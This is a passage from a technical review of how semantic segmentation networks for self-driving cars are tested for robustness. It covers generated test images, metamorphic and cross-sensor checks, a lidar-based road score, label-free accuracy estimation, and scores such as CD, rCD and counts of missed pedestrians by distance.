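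Woodlief and colleagues generated 50,000 images with each of their three changes and ran five networks on all 150,000. The networks date from 2018 to 2021 and were the highest-ranked on Cityscapes among those with public code and trained weights. A test counted as a failure if the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point compared with the original image. In total, 884 images caused 1,210 failures, so about 0.6% of the images made at least one network fail. Added cars caused 877 failures, added people 280 and new colours 53.

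In the examples they show, the network often mislabels whatever is behind the new object. Pasting a person in front of a bus makes one network label the bus as a train. Pasting a car in front of a truck makes the same network label part of the truck as building, and its score drops by 23.3 points.

Because of the one-point threshold, the test cannot detect when a network misses a small object. One percent of a Cityscapes frame is about 21,000 pixels, but the tool accepts pedestrians as short as 50 pixels, who might fill only 1,000. A network could miss such a person entirely and still pass, provided the rest of its output stayed the same.

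The three researchers then checked which failures were genuine by examining every image that caused a drop of at least 5 points and a 10% sample of the others. They rejected an image if any one of them found it unrealistic. The table shows the share they rejected.

| Network | Drop of 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
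| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | No failures |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | No failures |

EfficientPS had the most failures, 477. If its rejection rates hold for all of them, between about 220 and 270 are valid. For most networks, the larger drops were more likely to come from a bad image, which is awkward because a developer would want to examine the larger drops first.

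The rejected images include a car that is far too small for its surroundings, a car pasted over a person walking a dog, and a car with bright reflections under a cloudy sky. Forbidding all overlaps would prevent the second error, but it would also exclude realistic images in which one object partly hides another. Woodlief and colleagues also tried to automate the filtering with a classifier trained on about 48,000 original and generated images. It learned to distinguish original images from generated ones, but not good generated images from bad ones, which would have required training images already sorted by hand.

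The program never adds a shadow, so even the accepted images have a systematic flaw. Recolouring a car changes as many pixels as pasting one in but rarely causes a failure, which gives some reassurance that altering a large area is not enough by itself. But recolouring leaves the car's outline and shadow intact, so these results can't show whether a hard edge or a missing shadow caused the failures. Drawing the shadow into the failing images and running them again would be a more direct check.

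### Repainting photographs with a generative model

A generative model can change a whole scene at once. Older methods learned to transfer the weather of one set of images to another. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) notes that such methods do not strictly guarantee that the objects stay the same. Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing some of the noise at each step. In an editing model, a photograph and a written instruction guide this removal, so the model can redraw any part of the picture, including parts the instruction does not mention.

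In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) edited Cityscapes images with a model called CosXLEdit, using eight kinds of instruction, such as "change the season to winter with snow", and kept the original labels. They made 4,000 edited images from the 500 validation images, and people checked that each one was believable and that its layout had not changed. Layout mattered more, so if an edit turned a pedestrian orange, for example, they kept the image as long as the person was still recognisable.

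Suryanto and colleagues kept 3,920 images, or 98%. The rejected images included foggy scenes in which part of a person had dissolved into mist, a spring scene with a flower garden in place of the road, and autumn scenes with trees growing on top of buildings. They acknowledge that a single round of checking may have missed some errors.

The tested models were three convolutional networks (DeepLabv3+, ICNet and DDRNet) and three transformers (the smallest version of SegFormer, SETR and Mask2Former), all trained on the original images. On those images, the convolutional networks average 78.6% mIoU and the transformers 78.9%.

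| Edit | Images kept of 500 | Average loss, convolutional | Average loss, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 495 | 14.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Fog | 478 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Spring | 493 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Autumn | 466 | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| Snow | 488 | 52.1 | 21.8 |
| Sun | 500 | 28.4 | 18.0 |
| Night | 500 | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Dawn | 500 | 15.3 | 7.6 |

The transformers' scores drop less under every edit, and the gap is widest in snow, where DeepLabv3+ falls from 79.6% to 22.3% while Mask2Former still scores 62.8%.

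The networks learned from daylight photographs in fair weather, so it is strange that their scores fall more in generated sunshine than at generated night. Strong shadows and highlights may explain part of the drop, but signs and sky should not be hard to recognise on a sunny day. Averaged over the six networks, the IoU for traffic signs is 79.1% on the original images, 64.2% at night and 49.9% in sunshine, and the IoU for sky falls from 94.9% to 68.1% in sunshine. The editor may have redrawn the signs badly or given the sky an unusual texture, although all 500 images passed the human check.

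A simple control would be to run each image through the editor with a prompt that calls for no visible change, then measure the drop in score. The spring edits come closest to this, since Cityscapes already contains spring scenes, and they still lower the score by 7 points on average. Some of that drop probably comes from passing a photograph through the editor at all.

### A kerb under generated snow

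Snow makes the question of labels harder because it can hide a boundary without removing any object. Suppose that the label map of a street has 150,000 pixels of road and 50,000 of sidewalk. The editor covers both with snow and the kerb disappears. The network places the boundary too far to one side, labelling 10,000 sidewalk pixels as road and everything else correctly. Scored against the old labels, the results are:

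Sidewalk IoU = 40,000 / (40,000 + 0 + 10,000) = 0.80

Road IoU = 150,000 / (150,000 + 10,000 + 0) = 0.94

Whether the network made a mistake depends on what the picture shows. If a slight step in the snow or a row of parked cars still reveals the kerb, a careful person could find it, and so should the network. If the editor has painted a ridge of snow in a different place, a network that follows the ridge labels the picture correctly but loses points. If the snow is completely smooth, nobody could locate the kerb, so the score partly reflects luck.

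A tester could mark the strip around the hidden kerb as void, so that the evaluation ignores it. If the strip contains all 10,000 disputed pixels, the sidewalk IoU rises from 0.80 to 1.00 with no change in the network's output. But a real kerb would still be there under the snow, and a car that followed this output could drive onto the sidewalk. Reporting both values would be more honest, because the difference shows how much of the result depends on labels that the image may no longer support.

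The human check in Cityscape-Adverse probably would not catch such a case, because all the objects are still there and easy to recognise. The published scores are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. In the snow edits, a lawn and the sidewalk next to it both become flat white surfaces. Across the six networks, the average IoU for sidewalk is 82.1% in the spring edits and 36.1% in snow. The average for terrain (grass and similar ground) falls from 64.8% on the original images to 5.4% in snow.

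But doubtful labels can't explain the whole loss. Terrain is one of 19 classes, so its 59.4-point fall accounts for only about 3 of the 37 points of mIoU that the networks lose on average in snow. The IoU for buses also falls, from 88.9% to 39.3%, even though a bus with snow on its roof should still be labeled a bus. Either the networks are really worse at recognizing buses in snow, or the editor damaged the buses in the images.

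### Finding the feature that causes the failure

An edit such as "winter with snow" changes the light, the ground, the trees and the cars at once, so the tester cannot tell which change caused a failure. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) present a method for narrowing down the cause. The tester starts with a written requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The tester also makes a tree of features that should make no difference, such as the type and colour of the vehicle in front, with individual types and colours as branches.

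A diffusion model then edits one broad feature in images that the network handles correctly, and the program collects the edits that make the network fail. A vision-language model compares each failing image with its original and describes the differences. The program groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones to choose narrower edits for the next round. In the example of the vehicle ahead, the search went from the whole vehicle to its colour and then to particular colours, including teal, which was not in the original tree.

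None of the three networks tested performs semantic segmentation of road scenes. One computes steering and acceleration from images of CARLA streets, and another detects traffic cones and people from a small rover. The third segments photographs of Mars, but the test only checked whether it still found the large rocks. Its only reported failures came from generated dust storms, in 2.4% of the tests.

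The driving network was much more sensitive. Mozumder and colleagues ran about 1,000 tests for each feature, and the network wrongly accelerated in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle ahead, 11.3% with a blue vehicle and 10.5% with a truck. Combining features did not always raise the failure rate, which was 25.5% for green trucks.

Labels are less of a problem in this method because an edit only has to preserve the condition in the requirement. If the editor makes the vehicle ahead slightly wider, the pixel labels become wrong, but there is still a vehicle ahead. Automatic classifiers and a vision-language model checked whether the condition still held, and 93.4% of the edited images passed on average. The classifiers for the CARLA images have an average accuracy of 94.5%, so some of the images they rejected probably did meet the condition. Road segmentation would need a much stricter check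 because every boundary would have to stay in place.

The editor may still have caused some of the failures. When it replaced the whole background, the driving network passed only 9.7% of the tests requiring it not to steer left from the leftmost lane. Narrower edits of the background caused far fewer failures. The network had learned from simulated images, and a large edit may have made the picture unlike any of them. The editor is less likely to explain the difference between green and blue vehicles, because the same model produced both and the changes were similar in size.

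## Judging the output without new hand labels

A tester who films a new city in the rain soon has thousands of frames without label maps, and few projects can afford to label them all by hand. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, which means that there is no practical way to check whether a program's output is right.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) discusses the same problem for a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. It is easy to check that the path exists, but very hard to check that there is no shorter one. The paper suggests running the program again with the start and destination swapped. If every connection works in both directions, the two lengths must be equal. If the program returns 34 one way and 31 the other, at least one result is wrong, but if it returns 34 both times, both could still be wrong.

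Most checks that replace hand labels in segmentation can reveal some errors, but an output that passes them may still be wrong.

### Reusing the original labels

Corruption tests avoid the problem by reusing the original label map. Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, write this as

f(T(x)) ≈ y

Here x is the original image, T the change, f the network and y the label map. Because people made y by hand, the program can compute a full mIoU and detect errors that the network makes on both versions of the image. But it can't find errors in places that nobody has labelled. For example, corrupting the 500 Cityscapes validation images doesn't add any new streets to the test.

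The old labels must also still fit the new image. Mzoughi and colleagues check this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for which they set a limit of 20 decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the original and altered values. At a PSNR of 20 decibels, the typical difference is about 25 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Because MSE averages over the whole image, it is a poor measure of change to any one object. If a program changes every value by 100 steps in 1% of a frame, an area large enough to erase a nearby pedestrian, the PSNR is still 28 decibels. In one set of experiments, a search program combined several distortions and lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, to 6.4% at 24 decibels. PSNR alone isn't enough to tell whether a person could still have drawn the same boundaries in those images.

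### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a program's outputs for two related inputs, such as the rule above that the two path lengths must be equal. Checking it requires no label map, so a tester can apply it to any footage. Lu and colleagues test traffic light detectors with two such rules, both of which also apply to segmentation.

If the change leaves every object in place, the output should stay the same:

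f(T(x)) = f(x)

Light rain drawn over a photograph is an example. If the change moves or alters objects in a known way, the output should change in the same way:

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

If a program mirrors the photograph, for instance, the label map should be mirrored too.

*DeepRoad* (2018), an early example for driving, used a generative model to add two kinds of weather to road images. It found thousands of cases in which three driving networks behaved inconsistently. Those networks are now outdated, but the principle is still used.

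Requiring the two outputs to be identical is too strict for a label map with two million pixels, since a boundary may shift harmlessly by a pixel. The tester needs a tolerance, such as a minimum IoU between the outputs. Lu and colleagues use mAP, which allows for small shifts of a box and fell by 39.8% on their altered images. They judged 27.9% of these images unnatural but report that the unnatural ones had little effect on the models' performance.

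This example shows what a relation of the first type can and can't detect. A pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, and a program adds light fog that leaves the person clearly visible.

| Pixels labelled person, original | Pixels labelled person, fog | Result of the check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 300 | Failure | The network lost most of the person in the fog |
| 0 | 0 | Pass | The network missed the person both times |
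| 300 | 900 | Failure | The output in fog was the better one |

The second row is dangerous because a network that labels everything as road never changes its output, so it passes every such check. The third row shows that some of the counted failures may be improvements. If the fog does hide the person, the rule no longer applies.

### Comparing frames, cameras and models

A tester can also compare a network's outputs for consecutive video frames, which show nearly the same street, without altering any image. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention for Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation in Automated Driving*, Varghese, Roß and colleagues (2026) measure how steady the output is from frame to frame. A program estimates how far each pixel has moved (the optical flow), shifts the earlier label map to match, and compares it with the next one. Flickering boundaries and objects that vanish for a frame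 lower the score.

Stable output can still be wrong, though. Varghese and colleagues changed transformer networks to also use previous frames, and consistency improved by up to 9.2 percentage points but mIoU by at most 1.76. *ReferEverything* (2024), a paper on finding described objects in videos, notes that empty predictions would get a perfect score on its stability measure. Similarly, a network that misses the same pedestrian in every frame is perfectly consistent for that pedestrian. The check can also raise false alarms, for example when the flow estimate is wrong or a cyclist comes out from behind a van.

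*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) uses consecutive frames and a second camera to find cars that a detector missed. The first method tracks each detected car into the next frame. The second shifts detections from the right camera's image into the left one, using the difference in an object's position between the two images. Both methods flag a possible error where a car should be but the detector reports none. A classifier then separates real misses from false alarms, using features such as the position and size of the bounding box.

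The classifier trained only on images from a computer game, but on KITTI, a dataset of real German roads, it reached an average precision of up to 0.94, where 1 would mean that it ranked every real miss above every false alarm. For the same detector, tracking flagged 1,335 errors and the second camera flagged 1,509. Both methods flagged only 493 of the same errors, so each evidently finds many that the other misses.

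The 0.94 covers only cars that the detector found at least once, in another frame or in the other camera. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has anything to compare if the detector never finds a particular car. Zhou and colleagues add that two cameras can fail for the same reason, such as a strong shadow that appears in both images.

Comparing the outputs of several networks on one image has a similar weakness. If one labels a patch as sidewalk and the others label it as road, a person should check it. But if all of them were trained on Cityscapes, which has no heavy snow, they may well make the same mistake in heavy snow. Adding one network with different training data probably helps more than adding several more trained on Cityscapes.

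### What a camera and a lidar miss together

A sensor of a different type should share fewer errors with the camera. Cao, Jaber and colleagues tested how far this holds for object detection in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026). They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes, and used its human labels to record which detectors, if any, found each of 187,544 objects. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many of the camera detector's misses a comparison with lidar could reveal.

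| Objects | Found by both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Camera misses that lidar found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 36% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 72% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 54% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 43% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 24% |

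The comparison works best for objects close to the car. Overall, it would fail to find more than half of the camera detector's misses. The two detectors tend to miss the same objects. If their misses were independent, about 21% of all objects would be missed by both, but the actual share is 31%. Distance explains part of this overlap, since distant objects are hard for both, but the same pattern appears within each distance band.

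These figures probably overstate how many objects are missed entirely. Cao and colleagues count an object as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough when viewed from above, so a detector that spots a car but misjudges its distance may get no credit. A segmentation network doesn't have to estimate distance. Still, the figures show why agreement between two sensors is weak evidence that both are right.

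When the sensors disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor differs more from the prediction. A simpler option is to choose a task where one sensor is clearly more reliable and treat that sensor's output as correct.

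### The Sydney lidar study

Zhou and colleagues took this second option and used lidar to find the road. Lidar emits its own laser light, so shadows and low sun hardly affect it.

The team drove an electric vehicle along the same route around the University of Sydney every week for six months. Their network was ENet, a small, fast convolutional model trained on Cityscapes and then on about 200 local images that they had labelled by hand. Most of these images came from cloudy days without strong shadows, and from a different camera, so many conditions on the weekly drives were unfamiliar to the network.

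The program finds the road in five steps:

1. It corrects each lidar scan for the vehicle's movement during the scan and removes stray points, such as leaves in the wind.
2. It takes six rings of laser points on the ground ahead and finds where the vehicle's path crosses each ring. That spot must be free of obstacles, because the vehicle then drove over it without a collision.
3. From there it moves outwards along the ring and measures the angle between neighbouring points. On smooth asphalt the angle barely changes. At a kerb or a wall it jumps, and the program marks the edge of the road.
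4. It merges the road points from 20 earlier and 5 later scans, using wheel sensors and a motion sensor to work out how far the vehicle has moved between them.
5. It projects all these points into the camera image.

The scans have to be merged because a single scan is sparse and its closest points lie about two metres ahead of the vehicle. Earlier scans, taken from further back, fill in the ground directly in front of the vehicle, and later scans add road further away. The merged points cover about two thirds of the road in the image.

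The score for each image is

score = lidar road points that the network labels as road / all lidar road points

After looking through many images, Zhou and colleagues concluded that scores above 95% generally meant an acceptable result and scores below 85% usually meant a serious failure somewhere in the picture.

On a drive with almost no shadows, many images scored above 98%. With moderate shadows, the most common scores were around 96%. With strong shadows, the scores formed two groups, one above 95% and a smaller one around 84%. The network worked well on most of the route and failed in particular places, mainly where trees cast partial shade. An average score would not distinguish these local failures from slightly worse performance everywhere.

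Zhou and colleagues used GPS to plot the scores on a satellite image, which made these places visible. The network also did badly at the entrance and exit of an underground car park, where the camera needs time to adjust to the change in light. It did better on streets where the team had collected training images. After they retrained the network with artificially brightened and darkened images, one problem area had clearly fewer low scores. A carmaker could use such a map to decide where to collect more data or where the car should not yet drive itself.

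### Comparing ENet and Bonnet

Zhou and colleagues also compared ENet with Bonnet, another fast network. On Cityscapes, with the classes reduced to 12, Bonnet had a higher mIoU (68.4% against 66.8%), and the two networks scored almost the same on the road class. They then trained both networks on the local images and ran them on four of the weekly drives.

| Week | Start | Image condition | Shadows | ENet | Bonnet | Lead |
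|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 09:19 | Direct sunlight | Strong | 93.81% | 93.05% | ENet, 0.76 points |
| 14 | 11:01 | Good quality | None | 94.23% | 93.72% | ENet, 0.51 |
| 17 | 14:14 | Poor exposure | Strong | 91.22% | 92.70% | Bonnet, 1.48 |
| 18 | 14:14 | Poor exposure | Strong | 90.12% | 90.40% | Bonnet, 0.28 |

They read these results as showing that Bonnet is better on bright days with strong shadows and ENet is better in softer light. Week 12 contradicts this, because ENet was ahead despite direct sunlight and strong shadows. The time of day fits the results better, since ENet led on both morning drives and Bonnet led on both afternoon drives. Poor exposure also fits better. Four drives are too few to tell these explanations apart.

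The differences between the networks may be due to chance. They are all below 1.5 points, and Zhou and colleagues give no confidence intervals or results from repeated training runs. Consecutive frames also look almost the same, so a drive with thousands of frames contains far fewer independent samples. Their conclusion that the best network depends on the conditions is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Both networks are also outdated, though the lidar method works for any network with a road class.

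### Where the road score goes wrong

A more basic problem is that the score is the recall for road, TP / (TP + FN), which doesn't count false positives. A network that labels the whole image as road scores 100%.

Suppose the lidar road points cover 40,000 pixels, with 10,000 pixels of sidewalk next to them. Network A labels 38,000 of the road pixels and none of the sidewalk pixels as road. Network B labels all 50,000 pixels as road.

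| Network | Lidar score | IoU for road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38,000 / 40,000 = 95% | 38,000 / 40,000 = 0.95 |
| B | 40,000 / 40,000 = 100% | 40,000 / 50,000 = 0.80 |

The lidar score ranks B first, although B would let the car drive on the sidewalk. Zhou and colleagues write that strong shadows and the lights in the car park caused more false positives, particularly for road. Their score can't measure this, because it only falls when the network fails to recognise road. The comparison of ENet and Bonnet has the same problem, since the network with the higher average might just label more of each image as road.

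The lidar data could supply part of the missing information, because points beyond the detected edge belong to kerbs, walls, parked cars and other non-road objects. If the program also counted how many of these points the network labels as road, network B would lose its advantage.

Even then, the test would cover only one class. It wouldn't show whether the network recognises pedestrians or traffic signs, and it would leave out the third of the road that has no lidar points, much of which is probably far away.

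The method also counts lidar errors as network errors. Where the kerb is lowered for a driveway, the angle may change too little for the program to find the edge. It then marks the sidewalk as road, and a network that labels it correctly loses points. If the two sensors are misaligned by just one degree, a lidar point 20 metres away shifts by about 35 centimetres, which is enough to put it on the wrong side of a kerb.

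Merging the scans can produce wrong labels when something moves. The lidar turns ten times per second, so the 20 earlier scans reach back two seconds. If a pedestrian has stepped onto the road in that time, points from earlier scans may be labeled as road, and some of them can land on the person's legs in the image. These points lower the score of a network that labels the person correctly, but not of one that misses the person.

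Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method could also monitor a network while the vehicle is driving. But the five later scans take half a second to arrive, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 7 metres in that time. A live version could leave them out, though it would then check less of the road ahead.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

More recent methods estimate a network's score on new images without a second sensor. Much of this work on segmentation comes from medical imaging, where hospitals use different scanners and only specialists can label the images. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) propose one such method in *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data*.

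In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) start from the probabilities that a network gives each class. If these were accurate, the average probability of the predicted class would match the share of correct pixels. For example, if a network labels 1,000 pixels as person with an average probability of 0.8, about 800 should be right and 200 wrong. If the probabilities for person in all other pixels add up to 200, the network has probably missed about 200 pixels of people. The estimated IoU for person is then 800 / (800 + 200 + 200), or 0.67.

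Networks often assign probabilities that are too high to their predictions, so Li and colleagues first adjust the probabilities on labelled images from the original setting until the estimated scores match the true ones. They adjust each class separately because a single adjustment would mostly fit the large classes. In a road scene, it could give the right total accuracy but be far off for pedestrians. They tested their tool, MOVAL, on photographs and medical images and report that it more than halved the estimation error for segmentation compared with earlier methods.

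This only works if the adjustment still holds in the new conditions. If a network gives a pedestrian at night a 99% probability of being road, the pedestrian's pixels add almost nothing to the estimated number of missed pixels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that such methods commonly assume that the images change but the relation between an image and its correct label doesn't. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) also notes that they must assume something about the type of shift. A tester can't check these assumptions without labels from the new conditions.

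*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a network's biases grow when conditions change, so estimates based only on its output become less reliable. Its method, FRAP, adds a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. FRAP combines both models' predictions into substitute labels and measures how well the tested network agrees with them. The foundation model brings in outside information, but the estimate will again be too high if both models mistake a snow-covered sidewalk for road.

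A small hand-labelled sample is still the most direct check on any of these estimates. At the Cityscapes rate, labelling 20 frames from the new conditions would take about 30 hours. Twenty frames are too few to measure mIoU precisely, especially for rare classes, but they could reveal a badly wrong estimate.

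## Turning errors into scores

After comparing every label map with the correct labels, testers have to summarize the errors in a few numbers. Fifteen corruptions at five severities give 75 mIoU values for each network, and how testers should combine them depends on what they want to know.

### Comparing a network with a reference

Kamann and Rother adapted two scores that Hendrycks and Dietterich had used for image recognition. Both scores are calculated from the degradation D, which is 1 − mIoU, so a network with an mIoU of 60.9% has a degradation of 39.1%.

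Corruption degradation (CD) compares the tested network with a reference network under one corruption:

CD = Σ D(s) of the tested network / Σ D(s) of the reference network

The sums run over the severity levels s. Relative corruption degradation (rCD) first subtracts each network's degradation on clean images:

rCD = Σ [D(s) − D(clean)] of the tested network / Σ [D(s) − D(clean)] of the reference network

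CD measures how bad the network's output is under a corruption such as blur, compared with the reference. rCD measures how much the blur worsens that output, again compared with the reference. For both, a value below 100% is better than the reference.

The table shows the calculation for defocus blur for two backbones of DeepLabv3+, with MobileNet-V2 as the reference. The blurred values are averages over the five levels. They give the same ratios as the sums because both sums are divided by five.

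| Backbone | Clean mIoU | Blurred mIoU | Degradation in blur | Loss from blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 (reference) | 72.0% | 49.0% | 51.0 | 23.0 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6% | 60.9% | 39.1 | 17.7 |
| Xception-71 / MobileNet-V2 | | | CD = 77% | rCD = 77% |

The two scores agree here, but they often don't. Under motion blur, GSCNN falls from 80.9% to 58.9%, and ICNet, a smaller and faster network, falls from 65.9% to 45.8%. With ICNet as the reference, GSCNN has a CD of 76% because it labels blurred streets much better, and an rCD of 110% because blur lowers its performance more.

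CD is more relevant than rCD for a car that has to drive with blurred images, because its planning software depends on the segmentation quality that remains. rCD is better for judging whether a design is fragile, but it favours networks that already perform poorly on clean images. For example, a network that labels every pixel as road has an rCD of 0%, the same as a network unaffected by any corruption.

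rCD also becomes unstable when the reference loses almost nothing. Under the mild lens blur that Kamann and Rother simulated, ICNet drops by only 0.7 points and DilatedNet by 7.5, which gives DilatedNet an rCD of 1,118%. They left this blur out when they averaged the scores over corruptions.

The choice of reference can change a ranking when CD is averaged over several corruptions, because dividing by the reference's degradation gives more weight to corruptions that the reference handles well. Under lens distortion, ICNet scores 35.7% and MobileNet-V2 65.5%, so an error there counts almost twice as much when MobileNet-V2 is the reference. Averaged over brightness, saturation and lens distortion, GSCNN has a slightly lower CD than Xception-71 when ICNet is the reference (56.8% against 57.4%). When MobileNet-V2 is the reference, Xception-71 has a clearly lower CD than GSCNN (76% against 86%).

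### Scores for the worst case

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses no reference network. Its generalization ability measure (GAM) is the lowest mIoU that a network reaches under any corruption c at one severity:

GAM(s) = min over c of mIoU(s, c)

At level 3, for example, GAM measures how bad the output gets under the most damaging of the 15 corruptions for that network. The reliability measure (ReM) measures how much mIoU remains under an adversarial attack. ReM values can only be interpreted alongside the attack's limits, so the notation includes the largest permitted change and the number of rounds, such as 8 steps of colour value and 20 rounds.

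Both scores are optimistic estimates of the true worst case, because a corruption missing from the list or a stronger attack could lower the mIoU further.

A minimum also ignores most of the data. If one corruption function is much harsher than the others at the same level, GAM mainly measures performance under that function. This happened in the benchmark's tests of object detectors, which included a further set of corruptions. The detectors did reasonably well under most of them but failed almost completely under a few, including two kinds of motion blur. Their GAM values were so low that they gave little evidence on whether robustness to corruptions correlates with robustness to attacks. ReM has the same problem in segmentation. When the attack may change every colour value by 8 steps, almost all networks score near zero, so ReM can no longer distinguish between them.

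### Three scores, three winners

Kamann and Rother's results for 12 networks on Cityscapes show how much this choice matters. The table lists the best network by each of three measures.

| Network | Clean mIoU | Average over 19 corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSCNN | **80.9%** | 41.7% | 2.6% (impulse noise) |
| DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 | 78.6% | **46.8%** | 10.8% (impulse noise) |
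| DeepLabv3+ with Xception-41 | 77.8% | 46.0% | **17.0%** (Gaussian noise) |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic on the published values, which are averages over severity levels. For noise, the averages cover only the three weakest levels. The last column is therefore milder than a GAM, which takes the minimum at a single level. The order might change if all five noise levels were included.

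The average depends on which corruptions are in the list. Xception-71 leads GSCNN by 5 points on the full list, but without the five noise functions and the lens distortion they score 52.4% and 52.3%. A plain average gives every corruption equal weight, regardless of how common or important it is, and Kamann and Rother's list contains five kinds of noise and one kind of fog. A tester who knew how often a fleet of cars meets each condition could weight the average accordingly. Scoring by the worst case ignores frequency, which makes sense if a single failure is unacceptable and the condition occurs on the road, but less sense if the worst corruption is a level of impulse noise that no working camera produces.

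### What mIoU leaves out

All of these scores rest on mIoU and share its weaknesses, starting with the small influence of distant objects.

An object's height in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's actual height, divided by its distance. If the Cityscapes camera has a focal length of about 2,260 pixels, a pedestrian 1.75 metres tall and half a metre wide appears 79 pixels tall and 23 wide at 50 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in 3.6 seconds. The rectangle around the pedestrian covers 0.085% of the frame, and the body fills perhaps two thirds of it, or 1,200 pixels.

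A person 10 metres from the camera covers 25 times as many pixels as the same person at 50 metres. If an image contains one pedestrian at each distance and the network labels the near one perfectly but misses the far one entirely, the IoU for the person class is 25/26, or 96%.

*Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting a separate IoU for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total). This would help with signs and very distant people, but the pedestrian at 50 metres would still count as a large object because the rectangle around them has about 1,800 pixels. Measured by that rectangle, pedestrians only count as small beyond about 66 metres.

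The IoU for the person class falls by the same amount whatever the network mistakes a person for. In blurred images, Kamann and Rother saw networks overlook some distant people and label others as riders. The label "rider" still indicates to a planner that someone is there.

IoU also does not measure how errors are spread over time. Suppose a camera delivers ten frames per second and the network misses a pedestrian in five of ten frames. If it misses every second frame, the planner gets a new sighting every 0.2 seconds. If it misses five frames in a row, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres without a sighting. The IoU is about 50% in both cases, as long as the pedestrian's size barely changes.

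Switching to another standard score doesn't solve these problems. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that mIoU, pixel accuracy and mean class accuracy correlate strongly across its networks, and therefore analysed only mIoU. But all three scores are calculated from pixel counts, so they would correlate even if missing a distant pedestrian had little effect on any of them.

### Counting missed pedestrians by distance

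In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (2021), Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues at the University of Wuppertal counted people instead of pixels. They used 50 computer-generated street images containing 893 pedestrians to test a version of DeepLabv3+ that had reached 83.5% mIoU on Cityscapes. The simulator supplied the distance of every pixel, which lidar or radar could provide on a real car.

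The first step is to decide whether the network has detected a given pedestrian. Two pedestrians side by side may form one patch in the label map, and each would then have an IoU of only about 50% with that patch, even if every pixel were right. Brüggemann and colleagues therefore use a "fair" IoU, which removes the correctly labelled pixels of other people from the union, so both pedestrians score close to 100%. A person counts as missed if their fair IoU is at or below a chosen threshold.

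The second step checks whether the miss matters, using three nested zones ahead of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. The smallest is 12.5 metres long, the stated distance for emergency braking. The next is 25 metres long, for normal braking, and the largest is 50 metres long, twice the normal braking distance.

| Area | Pedestrians | Missed completely | Fair IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
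| All distances | 893 | 244 (27%) | 659 (74%) |
| 50-metre zone | 305 | 15 (5%) | 125 (41%) |
| 25-metre zone | 95 | 1 (1%) | 12 (13%) |
| 12.5-metre zone | 32 | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |

The network missed 244 pedestrians completely, and 229 of them were outside all three zones. Brüggemann and colleagues conclude that most misses are not relevant. That follows from their zones, but the person missed within 12.5 metres is the most important result in the table. By their reasoning, the car could no longer stop in time for that person and would have to swerve. The smallest zone contained only 32 pedestrians, so the true miss rate there could easily be well below or above 3%.

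The threshold strongly affects the number of misses. In the 50-metre zone, the network missed 15 people by the strict definition, but 125 if a fair IoU of 50% or less counts as a miss. The appropriate number depends on the software that receives the label map, which often filters out small or ragged patches. If it discards a pedestrian because only the legs are labelled correctly, the higher count is more accurate.

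Brüggemann and colleagues call the zones placeholders for reachable areas that still need scientific proof. The zones are based on dry asphalt and don't account for which way pedestrians are walking, so a child running towards the road from just outside a zone counts as irrelevant. Their lengths also include only braking distance. Half a second of delay before the brakes respond would add 7 metres to each length at 50 km/h, and a wet road would add more.

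The framework evaluates single images, though Brüggemann and colleagues planned to add checks over consecutive frames. It also lists only real pedestrians, so it ignores false positives, which could make a car brake for no reason.

A robustness test could count the people a model misses within 25 metres before and after each corruption. Learning that fog raises this count from 1 to 9, for example, would be far more useful to a safety engineer than learning that mIoU fell, although counts this small would require many more images to be reliable.

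### Weighting errors by how dangerous they are

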